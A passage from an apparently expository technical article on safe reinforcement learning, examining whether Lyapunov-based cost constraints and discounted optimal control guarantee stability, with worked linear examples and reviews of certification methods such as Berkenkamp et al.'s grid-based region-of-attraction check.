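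L can also be zero over a whole region. For the point that circles an unstable centre, every state within distance 2 of the centre has zero future cost, so L = 0 satisfies the inequality throughout that disc. This L has the same value at the centre and on the circle, so it can't be used to tell which of them the point approaches.

The reverse can happen as well. With an equal margin in every state, L works out as

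L(x) = D(x) + d₀ − D(x₀)

which is the baseline's constraint value function raised by the unused budget. If the baseline has any budget left, L is above zero everywhere, including at an equilibrium where no cost is ever incurred. A stability Lyapunov function has to be zero there. One could subtract the constant, but that only gives back D, with the same room to grow.

The linear program can make matters worse for stability because it gives the largest margin to the state that the baseline visits least. Rarely visited states are often the ones a disturbance would push the system into, and the policy's actions there determine whether the system recovers. A large margin in these states makes sense for a budget on expected cost, because rare visits add little to the total.

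### The version without discounting

The rearrangement above does not apply to the main results of *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which use undiscounted sums. With γ = 1, the inequality is

d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

and L must be zero at a terminal state, where the run ends. L can no longer grow in expectation. If the terminal state is a goal, this looks a good deal like a proof that the system reaches the goal.

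Chow and his co-authors assume, rather than prove, that every policy reaches the terminal state within some fixed number of steps. They justify this by noting that most learning algorithms stop a run after a time limit. In that case, "terminal" may mean only that time has run out, wherever the agent happens to be. The assumption also plays the same role as discounting in the earlier proof, because it makes the sum of costs finite and ensures that repeatedly applying the Bellman operator leads to D.

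The inequality alone would not make an agent reach its goal. Without a time limit, an agent could stand still forever in an obstacle-free cell. Its cost would be zero and its state would never change, so the inequality would reduce to L(x) ≤ L(x), which is true for any L.

The auxiliary cost does not fix this. With an equal margin ε in every state, L is the baseline's expected remaining cost plus ε times its expected remaining number of steps. Under the baseline, L falls by at least ε per step on average and is zero only at the terminal state, as a function that proves arrival should. But this L exists only because the baseline's expected number of steps is finite, so it can't be evidence that the number is finite. The new policy also doesn't have to lower L by ε. It only has to avoid raising L, which it can do by standing still in an obstacle-free cell. In the robot example above, a policy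 that stopped at the fork would meet this condition. The agent moves towards the goal because the task cost penalizes every step.

### What the experiments measured

The planning experiments in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* use a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal on the opposite side. It receives a reward of −1 for each move and 1,000 for reaching the goal. With probability 0.05, it moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the grid, the constraint budget is 5 and a run lasts at most 200 steps. Results are averaged over 20 trials.

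With a known model, safe policy iteration met the budget and earned good returns at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. Safe value iteration also stayed within budget, but its returns fell as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities. Two older approaches that replace the constraint with a stricter one always stayed within budget but hardly improved on their cautious starting policy. At every step, one of them limits the expected cost of the next step to the budget divided by the maximum number of steps, here 5/200 = 0.025, so it allows almost no worthwhile shortcuts.

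Linear programming can solve such a grid exactly, but it is slow. It took more than 9,500 seconds on a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, in about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each.

In a second set of experiments, the agent learned without a model, from either its grid position or an image of the map, with budgets of 1 and 5. The proof assumes a baseline policy within budget, but the Lyapunov-based algorithms started from a random policy, which did not necessarily meet that condition. Once they found a policy within budget, all later policies stayed within it. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and exceeded the budget more, even after an extensive search for a good multiplier.

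Chow and colleagues ran the experiments with continuous actions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. They used four tasks, in which the budget applies to the total cost of an episode. Some budgets depend on whether they combined the method with DDPG or PPO, two standard learning algorithms.

| Task | What adds 1 to the constraint cost | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
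| HalfCheetah-Safe: a two-legged robot runs | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle: a point mass follows a wide circle | A step more than 2.5 from the centre line | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather: a point mass collects apples | Collecting a bomb | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather: a four-legged robot collects apples | Collecting a bomb | Up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

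Chow and colleagues reported that the Lyapunov-based algorithms quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there. The unconstrained algorithms exceeded the limit, and the Lagrangian method's cost moved back and forth across it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and broke the constraint less. The parameter-projection version of PPO also stood in for CPO, so they did not test CPO separately in its original form.

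The Lyapunov methods did not always outperform the Lagrangian method. In the 2019 preprint by Chow and colleagues, the Lagrangian method had much higher returns on Point-Circle with DDPG, but also more violations, and with PPO the methods performed about equally. The published curves show the best settings for each algorithm, selected for both return and constraint satisfaction, so they are weaker evidence of how the algorithms would behave without such tuning. The budget of 10 in Ant-Gather may not have constrained anything, because the task has 8 bombs and no policy could exceed the budget if each can be collected only once.

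These tasks test cost limits, and some relate to stability but don't measure it. The preprint gives "stability and safety" as the reason for limiting the cheetah's speed. The budget allows the cheetah to exceed the speed limit on a quarter of its steps, and the experiment did not test whether it regains its gait after a push. In Ant-Gather, the four-legged robot can fall over, which is a clear loss of stability. A fall reduces the reward by 20 points, but the constraint does not cover it.

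In the last experiment, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away with a laser range sensor but no map. The constraint cost depended on the robot's speed in collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. It trained in a simulated office of 22 by 18 metres. An attempt counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before using up its collision budget. The Lyapunov-based algorithms succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian ones, but every method, including the Lyapunov-based ones, finished training with a constraint cost above the budget. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and randomness, and suggest that the budget may have been too strict.

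In a larger simulated building (60 by 47 metres), with goals up to 15 metres away, all methods succeeded less often as the distance to the goal grew, but the Lyapunov-based ones still did better than the others. Chow and colleagues then put a policy trained with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 km/h. The robot travelled about 500 metres through office corridors, avoided furniture and people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path.

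The robot also wobbled, although it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. A control engineer would want to know whether such a wobble dies out or grows. Neither the training nor the reported measurements could show this, because the constraint cost is zero as long as the robot hits nothing. Across all three papers, the measurements are returns, accumulated constraint costs and success rates, and no experiment displaces a system from an equilibrium to see whether it comes back.

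### Later work on the same inequality

These results date from 2018 to 2021, and later researchers have mostly extended the method to other forms of constraint satisfaction. In *Lyapunov-based Uncertainty-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) addressed situations unlike those an agent encountered in training. They kept the state-by-state constraint and added an estimate of the probability of a violation, so the agent could choose more cautious actions when uncertainty was high.

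Another extension limits the probability that a run ever enters a hazardous region. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how to write this as a cost constraint. One adds a marker to the state that records whether the agent has entered the region before, and assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected total cost then equals the probability of entering the region. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, built on this idea to learn the set of states from which an agent can stay out of danger with high enough probability. Their Lyapunov function restricts each policy update so that this set expands as learning proceeds.

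A limit on the probability of entering a region is easier to interpret than a discounted total, and it doesn't count later events less than earlier ones. But it concerns only the region the designer has marked as hazardous. The point that circles an unstable centre never enters a hazardous region, so its probability of entering one is zero.

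## When does a bound on cost imply stability?

A bound on cost implies stability if the cost grows with distance from the equilibrium, the bound holds from every nearby state, and discounting is weak enough. The argument is simplest without discounting or noise, each of which adds a condition.

### Undiscounted costs

If the expected undiscounted total, E[ d(x₀) + d(x₁) + … ], is finite, then d(xₜ) tends to zero with probability one. This is because a non-negative quantity with a finite mean is finite with probability one, so the costs in almost every run have a finite sum, and the terms of such a sum tend to zero.

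If the cost d is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, its tending to zero implies only that violations eventually stop. The state converges to the equilibrium from the given initial state if the cost tends to zero and also satisfies d(x) ≥ α(‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The squared distance is one such cost. Convergence follows because if the state kept returning to a distance of at least r > 0, the cost would keep returning to at least α(r) > 0 and could not tend to zero.

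A system can converge to an equilibrium without being stable there, as the pole that can only turn clockwise showed. Suppose the pole's cost at each step is 1 − cos θ, which is 0 when it is upright and 2 when it hangs straight down. Each step turns the pole by 0.1 times this cost, and a pole that starts at θ₀ turns through a total of 2π − θ₀, so its total cost is 10(2π − θ₀). From 0.01 radians clockwise of upright that is about 62.7, while from exactly upright it is 0. The total cost is finite from every start, but it doesn't shrink to 0 as the start approaches upright from the clockwise side.

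The missing condition is an upper bound D(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), where α₂ is another continuous, increasing function that is zero at zero. In a system without randomness, no single step can cost more than the whole run, so at every step

α(‖xₜ‖) ≤ D(x₀) ≤ α₂(‖x₀‖)

If the system starts close enough to the equilibrium, the right-hand side is as small as one likes, and so is every later distance from the equilibrium. This is Lyapunov stability, which together with convergence gives asymptotic stability.

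With randomness, a similar argument limits the probability that a run ever reaches distance r. Such a run has a total cost of at least α(r), so by Markov's inequality this probability is at most D(x₀)/α(r). For example, with cost x² and an expected total of 0.04, the chance of ever reaching distance 1 is at most 4%.

### Persistent noise

Persistent noise makes the undiscounted total cost infinite, as the earlier example xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + wₜ showed. One remedy is to bound the long-run average cost per step, which is about 5.3σ² in that example, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For a random walk, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + wₜ, the mean square grows by σ² at every step and the average is infinite, so a finite average distinguishes the two systems. But no finite stretch of a run affects the long-run average, and the average can stay small despite large excursions if they are rare enough. Researchers who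 need a limit that holds at every late step use a boundedness notion such as UUB instead.

Discounting also keeps the total finite, but it changes what the total says about the state.

### The condition under discounting

Leave noise aside for the moment. Solving the one-step relation D(x) = d(x) + γD(x′) for D(x′) and subtracting D(x) gives

D(x′) − D(x) = [ (1 − γ) D(x) − d(x) ] / γ

So D decreases exactly when D(x) < d(x)/(1 − γ). The right-hand side is the discounted total cost if every step from x onward had the present cost d(x). D therefore falls when the discounted average cost from x onward is less than d(x). At γ = 0.9, D(x) must be less than 10 times d(x), and at γ = 0.99, less than 100 times.

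Now suppose that D(x) ≤ C·d(x) in every state, for some constant C below 1/(1 − γ). Then d(x) is at least D(x)/C, and the equation becomes

D(x′) ≤ [ (C − 1)/(Cγ) ] · D(x)

The factor in brackets is less than 1 precisely because C is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and C = 5, the factor is about 0.89, so D shrinks by at least 11% per step.

Turning this into a statement about the state requires the same two bounds as before, α₁(‖x‖) ≤ d(x) and D(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), with both functions continuous, increasing and zero at zero. For the result to cover every starting state, α₁ must also grow without limit. D is then a stability Lyapunov function, and as it shrinks geometrically, the bound it places on the distance also shrinks. If d is itself bounded above by a function of ‖x‖ like α₂, the upper bound on D follows from D ≤ C·d. D need not be continuous away from the equilibrium, because the two bounds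 replace the continuity assumption in Lyapunov's theorem.

*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher, 2015) proves a continuous-time version, in which the cost at time t has weight e^(−rt). If the running cost is at least K times the optimal value function, with K greater than the discount rate r, then the value function decays at least as fast as e^(−(K−r)t). *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2017) proves the discrete-time result above. Both papers concern policies that minimise the cost, but the discrete-time derivation uses only the one-step relation, which holds for the D of any fixed policy.

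The 2017 paper also covers the case where the bound D ≤ C·d fails very close to the equilibrium or very far from it. If the bound holds over a wide enough range of distances in between, the state enters a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stays there. Control theorists call this practical asymptotic stability.

Most safe reinforcement learning uses a cost of 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside it. Inside the set, D ≤ C·d then requires D to be zero, so the system never leaves once it has entered. Outside, the condition becomes D ≤ C, so the system must enter soon, within at most 68 steps if γ = 0.99 and C = 50. The condition therefore guarantees that the safe set is forward invariant and that the system reaches it from outside, which is much more than a CMDP guarantees. It still does not restrict motion inside the set, so the point that circles an unstable centre meets it with C =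 1.

### One starting state is not enough

A CMDP limits D only at the starting state, which is enough to ensure stability in one special case. For the one-number linear system with cost x², D(x) = x²/(1 − γa²), so the ratio of D to d is the same in every state, and D at a single starting state determines it. With γ = 0.9 and x₀ = 1, a budget below 10 requires |a| < 1, so every policy that meets it is stable. A budget of 10 allows a = 1, and a budget of 20 allows the unstable a = 1.02, whose cost is 15.7.

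The critical budget is d(x₀)/(1 − γ), so it depends on both the initial state and the discount factor. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the state started at 0.1 and grew by 0.4% per step within a budget of 5. The critical budget there is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so the budget was five times too large to guarantee stability.

The shortcut does not work with a second state variable. The system with a hidden unstable direction had a discounted cost of 1.29 from its starting state, where d was 1, so the ratio there was 1.29. This is far below 10, yet the equilibrium is unstable, because the ratio is infinite at states just beside the path.

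A stable system can also fail the condition. The overshooting example, xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = 0.9 yₜ, is asymptotically stable. With cost x² + y² and γ = 0.9, the present cost at x = 0, y = 1 is 1, and D rises from about 82 to about 90 after one step. A ratio of D to present cost above 1/(1 − γ) shows only that D is not a Lyapunov function for the system, and another function may be.

By the same algebra, the constraint Lyapunov function L of the previous section would decrease in a system without randomness if it also satisfied L(x) ≤ C·d(x) in every state, with C below 1/(1 − γ). Together with the bounds above, that decrease would prove stability. An equal margin in every state rules out the condition L(x) ≤ C·d(x), because it keeps L above zero at the equilibrium.

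### Optimal policies can be unstable too

It may seem that an agent that minimises a cost such as x² + u² would bring the state back to zero in any case. Consider x′ = 2x + u, where u is the control input. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The lowest achievable discounted cost has the form V(x) = Px², and the best u minimises

x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), so the closed loop is

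x′ = 2x/(1 + γP)

This is stable exactly when γP > 1. Substituting the best u back into the expression and setting the result equal to Px² gives

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

whose positive solution satisfies γP = 1 at γ = 1/3. Below that value, the optimal policy lets the state grow.

| γ | Factor by which the optimal closed loop multiplies the state | Optimal cost V(x) | x²/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
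| 0.2 | 1.38 | 2.24x² | 1.25x² |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3x² | 1.5x² |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 3.56x² | 2x² |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 4x² | 4x² |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 4.16x² | 10x² |

At γ = 0.2, the state grows by 38% per step, but the discounted cost is finite at 2.24x². Any linear policy that stabilises the system has a cost above 2.5x², because control adds to the cost immediately, while discounting gives little weight to the later growth it prevents.

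A better learning algorithm does not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that their policy-gradient method converges exponentially fast to the optimal policy from any linear starting policy with finite cost. Applied to this system at γ = 0.2, it would converge to the controller that multiplies the state by 1.38. According to de Brusse and colleagues, a common remedy is to raise the discount factor step by step until it is close or equal to 1. Casas and Kunisch (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors*, note that optimal-control formulations of stabilisation do not use a discounted cost.

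### Costs that measure only part of the state

The derivation so far needs a cost that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. Many costs don't meet this requirement because they measure only some components of the state, such as position but not speed. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) replaced the requirement with two assumptions. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) extends these assumptions to systems and costs that change over time.

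Cost-controllability means that from every state x, the lowest achievable cost V(x) is at most α_V(‖x‖), where α_V is increasing, zero at zero and the same for every discount factor. Informally, some sequence of controls can bring the system to the origin at a low total cost, which is lower the closer the system starts. This holds if some sequence makes the stage cost shrink exponentially, because if the cost at step t is at most α(‖x‖)e^(−λt), the total is at most α(‖x‖)/(1 − e^(−λ)).

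Detectability means that a state far from the equilibrium cannot go on incurring low costs for ever. Suppose the cost is x² and a second component obeys yₜ₊₁ = 0.5 yₜ + xₜ. Once x goes to zero, y follows, so the cost detects y although it does not contain it. If y instead obeyed yₜ₊₁ = 1.1 yₜ, it could grow for ever at no cost. Formally, there must be a non-negative function W, itself below an increasing function of the distance that is zero at zero, such that under every control

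W(x′) − W(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) + d

where d is the stage cost. In the example, W = y²/4 works.

Under these assumptions V + W/γ takes over the role of D. Adding the change in V to 1/γ times the change in W cancels the stage cost and leaves a total change of at most

[ (1 − γ) V(x) − α(‖x‖) ] / γ

This has the same form as before, with α(‖x‖) in place of the cost. At distances between a small δ and a large Δ from the equilibrium, V is at most α_V(Δ) and α(‖x‖) is at least α(δ), so the function decreases throughout that range if γ is greater than 1 − α(δ)/α_V(Δ). This is the idea behind the semiglobal practical stability result of Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues. The optimal policy brings the state from any set of starting states, however large, into any target region around the equilibrium, however small, if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. A larger set of starting states or a smaller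 target may require a larger γ.

When the bounds are proportional to each other, a single discount factor works for all starting states. If α is a_ℓ times some measure of distance and V + W is at most a_V times the same measure, any γ above 1 − a_ℓ/a_V gives exponential convergence. Benahmed and colleagues apply this to the non-holonomic integrator, a standard simplified model of a vehicle that cannot move sideways. The cost in this example includes every component of the state, so W = 0 and a_ℓ = 1, and a_V is 22/5. The optimal policy is therefore stabilising for every γ above 17/22, or about 0.77. When W = 0 and a_ℓ = 1, the formula rearranges to the condition C < 1/(1 − γ), with C = a_V.

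The 0-or-1 cost of a typical CMDP does not satisfy this detectability condition for an equilibrium inside the safe set, because the state can stay anywhere in the set while the cost remains zero.

Gaitsgory and colleagues use another approach, called strict dissipativity, in their 2017 paper. They add λ(x) − γλ(x′) to the cost of each step, where λ is a bounded function. In the discounted sum these terms cancel except for λ(x₀), which no policy can change, so the optimal policies stay the same. If some λ makes the new cost positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, one can apply the 1/(1 − γ) condition to it.

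The example is again x′ = 2x + u, but with a cost of u² alone. Without a limit on the state, the lowest-cost policy is u = 0, and the state doubles at every step. If the state must stay between −1 and 1, that policy is no longer allowed, and the optimal closed loop becomes x′ = x/(2γ), which is stable for every γ between 0.5 and 1. Here λ(x) = −1.5x² makes the new cost positive. In this case the hard limit on the state, not the cost, rules out the unstable policy.

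When the cost measures money or energy instead of distance from a chosen point, the steady state to which the optimal closed loop converges depends in general on the discount factor γ, as *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) shows. Changing γ may therefore produce a stable system that settles at a different steady state.

### How conservative the conditions are

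For linear systems with quadratic costs, we can check how conservative these conditions are, because the closed-loop eigenvalues determine exactly whether the system is stable. For a cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the optimal value function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that depends on γ. The condition V(x) < xᵀQx/(1 − γ) for every nonzero x guarantees stability. In the table above, where Q = 1, it holds only for γ greater than 0.75, although the optimal policy is stable from 1/3 upwards.

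The gap between the true threshold and the guaranteed one can be much wider. In the two-variable example of de Brusse and colleagues, the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 0.12. A published condition guarantees stability only from γ = 0.97, even though it also counts the cost of control, which makes it easier to satisfy. De Brusse and colleagues propose a condition that guarantees stability from 0.30. It adds a term for how strongly the controls act on the system, and its proof works directly with the eigenvalues instead of showing that V decreases. For x′ = 2x + u, the new condition gives the exact threshold of 1/3.

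They also prove a necessary and sufficient condition: the sum of γV and a quadratic term must decrease along the closed loop, though V alone need not. The quadratic term may be negative in some directions. But testing this condition requires the closed-loop matrix, and anyone who has that matrix can check stability directly from its eigenvalues. The older conditions need only the costs, the discount factor, the value function and in one case the controller, all of which an agent could estimate without a model, while the sharper conditions require some knowledge of the dynamics.

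De Brusse and colleagues offer a variant of policy iteration that avoids the optimal controller when it is unstable. It starts from a stabilising controller, computes the usual improvement, and moves only part of the way towards it, so that the closed loop stays stable. The cost never rises between rounds. In their example at γ = 0.1, the value function comes close to the optimal one after about 40 rounds, but a small gap remains, which is unavoidable because the optimal controller is unstable.

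### Random systems

Noise breaks the bound D ≤ C·d at the equilibrium itself. For xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + wₜ with cost x² and γ = 0.9,

D(x) ≈ 3.7x² + 33σ²

At x = 0 the present cost is zero but D is 33σ², so no constant C satisfies the condition there. The condition can still hold farther from zero. D falls on average wherever D < 10x², which means x² > 5.3σ². The mean of xₜ² settles at this threshold of 5.3σ², so the state is drawn towards a region rather than a point.

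As γ approaches 1, the constant term grows without limit; at γ = 0.99 it is about 500σ². *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* deals with this by subtracting c/(1 − γ) from the value function, where c is roughly the average cost per step that noise makes unavoidable. Only the remainder has to satisfy a cost-controllability bound that is the same for every γ. The detectability condition also gains a constant, which represents the disturbance from noise at each step.

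Under these assumptions, the paper proves semiglobal practical recurrence, which is weaker than stability. For any bounded set of starting states and any probability p, if γ is close enough to 1, the state enters a certain set around the equilibrium within a fixed number of steps with probability greater than 1 − p. With high probability, it also stays within some larger bounded set for any chosen length of time, though it may eventually leave. The paper uses an example from earlier work on random systems, in which a robot walking over randomly rough ground eventually falls with probability one but keeps returning to its walking postures until then. With additional continuity assumptions, the result still holds under small errors in the model.

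### Policies that are only nearly optimal

A learned policy is at best close to optimal. How much error the theory tolerates depends on whether the error shrinks near the equilibrium.

Suppose that in every state the learned policy costs at most m times the optimum, and that the optimal cost is at most C times the present cost. The policy's D is then at most mC times the present cost, so the policy is stabilising if mC < 1/(1 − γ). For x′ = 2x + u at γ = 0.9, the optimal cost is 4.16x² and the limit is 10x², so a policy could cost up to about 2.4 times the optimum in every state and still stabilise the system. At γ = 0.75, this test cannot confirm stability even for the optimal policy.

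Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher reach a similar conclusion for controls that an algorithm recomputes at intervals. If the cost of each computed control exceeds the optimal cost from the current state by at most a small enough fixed fraction, the value function still decays exponentially. The absolute error must therefore shrink as the state approaches the equilibrium.

A neural network's error need not vanish there. Suppose that the learned policy's cost exceeds the optimum by up to 0.1 in every state, again at γ = 0.9. Then D is at most 4.16x² + 0.1, and the argument guarantees a decrease only where |x| is greater than about 0.13. A step from inside that range can take the state further from zero, but the state eventually stays within about 0.44 of zero. Gaitsgory and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that a fixed error leaves only practical asymptotic stability, with a neighbourhood whose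 size depends on the error. In *Robust Recurrence*, too, the set to which the state returns grows with the gap between the policy's cost and the optimum.

All these results assume that the error bound holds in every state of the region, but a training curve shows an average over the runs' starting states. If those runs never disturb one component of the state, as in the earlier example with a hidden unstable direction, a policy that ignores that component can have zero measured error and still leave the system unstable.

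## How is the stability of a learned policy proved when a model is available?

To prove stability, one must identify an equilibrium and show that some function decreases along the closed loop at every state in some region. A cost constraint requires neither. Showing the decrease is the hard part, because the region contains infinitely many states and the next state depends on a policy that the learning algorithm keeps changing. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and action makes it possible to check states the system has never visited.

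### Allowing only actions that descend

The simplest way to handle a changing policy is to use a proof that holds whatever the policy chooses. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) designed a function L by hand and gave the agent only actions that lower it. L therefore decreases even if the agent learns badly or acts at random.

Their main theorem concerns a target set T and a function L that is positive outside T. Suppose that from every state outside T, every permitted action either takes the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0. Then the system reaches T from state x within ⌈L(x)/Δ⌉ steps, because otherwise L would fall to zero or below while the system was still outside T. A second theorem covers random systems. If L has an upper bound and every step has at least some fixed probability of such a drop, the system reaches T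 with probability one, and the probability that it is still outside T after k steps shrinks exponentially.

In the first of four tasks, a motor had to swing a hanging pendulum upright with at most 22.5% of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The agent therefore had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Perkins and Barto defined L as the energy the pendulum still needed to match that of a pendulum standing motionless upright. They designed two control laws, one at full torque and one at half, that push mostly in the direction of motion, and proved that each adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second. The agent chose between the two every second. Once L reached zero, the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted to the top.

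This agent reached the goal in every trial, and its longest took 35.2 seconds. An agent without the guarantee, choosing between constant torques and a controller for balancing near the top, reached the goal within the 900-second limit in only 50.4% of its first ten test trials. After training, however, it was faster, averaging 18.7 seconds against the first agent's 21.0. The quickest policies sometimes push against the motion to turn the pendulum round sooner, which the first agent could not do. Another agent had the two energy-raising control laws as well as the constant torques. Some of its test trials still timed out, since the guarantee holds only if every action available to the agent meets its conditions.

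The remaining tasks were a pendulum with random disturbances and a three-jointed robot arm with and without disturbances. For the arm without disturbances, the restricted agent had a higher final average cost than an unrestricted one (320 against 284), but the highest cost in any of its test trials was far lower (2,412 against 244,510). In the noisy pendulum task, the probability-one guarantee means little, because noise alone eventually brings the pendulum upright under any controller.

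These theorems guarantee that the system reaches its goal, but they do not always prove stability. The pendulum's L is zero at every state with the right energy, including some in which the pendulum is swinging quickly through its lowest point. If it starts at rest slightly to one side of upright, it has slightly too little energy, so the control laws push it further away and it returns only after almost a full turn. Like the pole that can only turn clockwise, it converges to an equilibrium that is not Lyapunov stable. The arm's L is zero only when the arm is at rest in the goal position. Without disturbances, the decrease in L therefore also proves asymptotic stability, as long as a control law that decreases L remains active after the arm arrives.

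The guarantee depends on knowing the dynamics, because Perkins and Barto used them to prove that each action lowers L. If friction in the real pendulum removes more energy than the motor adds, L stops decreasing and the agent may never reach the goal. Perkins and Barto also concede that an agent with known dynamics could do all its learning in simulation, where a fall does no harm.

### Certifying a region with an uncertain model

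Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, treat the true dynamics as the sum of a known approximate model and an unknown error, which the agent learns from measurements. The measurements may be noisy, but the system is deterministic. They define safety as stability, so the agent must not leave the region of attraction even while learning.

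A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, predicts the next state μ for each state and action. It also gives a standard deviation σ, which is smaller near past measurements. The central assumption is that the true next state lies within βσ of μ for a known number β. This must hold for all states, actions and stages of learning at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that they have a candidate Lyapunov function v and an initial policy that stabilises the system in some small region. Since the next state is uncertain, so is the value of v there, but it is at most

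u(x) = v(μ) + L_v β σ

where the Lipschitz constant L_v is the most that v can change per unit of distance. If u(x) < v(x), then v decreases at x.

To cover the states in between, they lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and demand a larger decrease at the grid points:

u(x) < v(x) − [ L_v L_f (1 + L_π) + L_v ] τ

Here L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Moving a distance τ away from a grid point changes v(x) by at most L_v τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together change by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The margin is the sum of the two bounds on the change in v, so if a grid point passes, v decreases at every state within τ of it.

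Even if v decreases from one state to the next, the check may fail at the next state. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore look for the largest c such that every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes. By Lyapunov's theorem, the states with v(x) ≤ c, known as a level set of v, are then certified to be in the region of attraction.

The closed loop x′ = 0.9x, with v(x) = x² and states between −1 and 1, shows how conservative the margin makes the test. Here L_v is 2 and the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, so the margin is (2 · 0.9 + 2)τ = 3.8τ. Since v falls by 0.19x² per step, a grid point passes only if x² > 20τ. With τ = 0.0005, every grid point within 0.1 of the equilibrium fails, even though the model is exact and the system is stable. A finer grid shrinks this region but cannot eliminate it, because the decrease in v tends to zero at the equilibrium while the margin is the same at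 every state. Close to the equilibrium, the proof relies on the initial policy.

The certified region can grow as the agent collects data. The agent takes measurements where the model is most uncertain, but only tries actions after which v is sure to be at most c. It therefore stays inside the level set, and the current policy can bring it back from any state there. New measurements reduce σ, which lowers u(x), so more grid points pass. With a further assumption about how smooth the model error is, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that a finite number of measurements is enough to match an ideal learner. This learner has the same v, grid and Lipschitz constants, but measures v at the next state to within a fixed accuracy.

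### The pendulum experiment and the cost of the grid

The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to keep it from falling once it leaned past a certain angle. The approximate model was linear, understated the mass and ignored friction, and the controller designed from it was stable only in a small region. Starting from this controller, the agent trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region was larger and lay within the true region of attraction. The learned policy performed much better than the initial controller, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

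The experiment uses a simplified version of the algorithm in the proofs. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable, so the agent improves the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for violating the decrease condition, and then certifies the new policy. If the certified region shrinks, the agent can go back to the previous policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

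Berkenkamp and colleagues also set β = 2, because the theoretical value was so conservative that it slowed learning. The error bound then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once. This makes the experiment's certificate weaker than the theorem's, because an error at a single grid point could invalidate it.

They used the value function as the candidate v, reasoning that it decreases whenever the cost is positive away from the equilibrium. That is true without discounting, but discounting can make the value function rise, as the previous section showed. In this method, a poor candidate makes the certified region smaller but still valid, because the check fails wherever v rises.

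A wrong error bound or an underestimated Lipschitz constant is more dangerous, because grid points may pass the check even though v rises at or near them, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake. The Lipschitz assumption fails for a walking robot, whose velocity jumps when a foot hits the ground.

The grid also limits the method to small systems. With τ = 0.0005, the example above needs 2,000 grid points for a single state variable. At 2,000 points per axis, the pendulum, with two variables, needs 4 million points, and the cart and pole, with four, needs 16 trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where it is needed. They also note that certification doesn't have to happen in real time, because the system can keep running safely under the last certified policy.

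### Certifying a policy after training

Many policies are trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without regard to stability. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) looks for a function that proves such a policy stable without changing the policy. A good policy may first have to move the system away from the goal, as when a pendulum swings back and forth before it rises, and this makes it hard to find a function that decreases at every step.

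They therefore ask for a decrease over several steps. A generalised Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M) · [ w₁V(x₁) + w₂V(x₂) + … + w_M V(x_M) ] < V(x)

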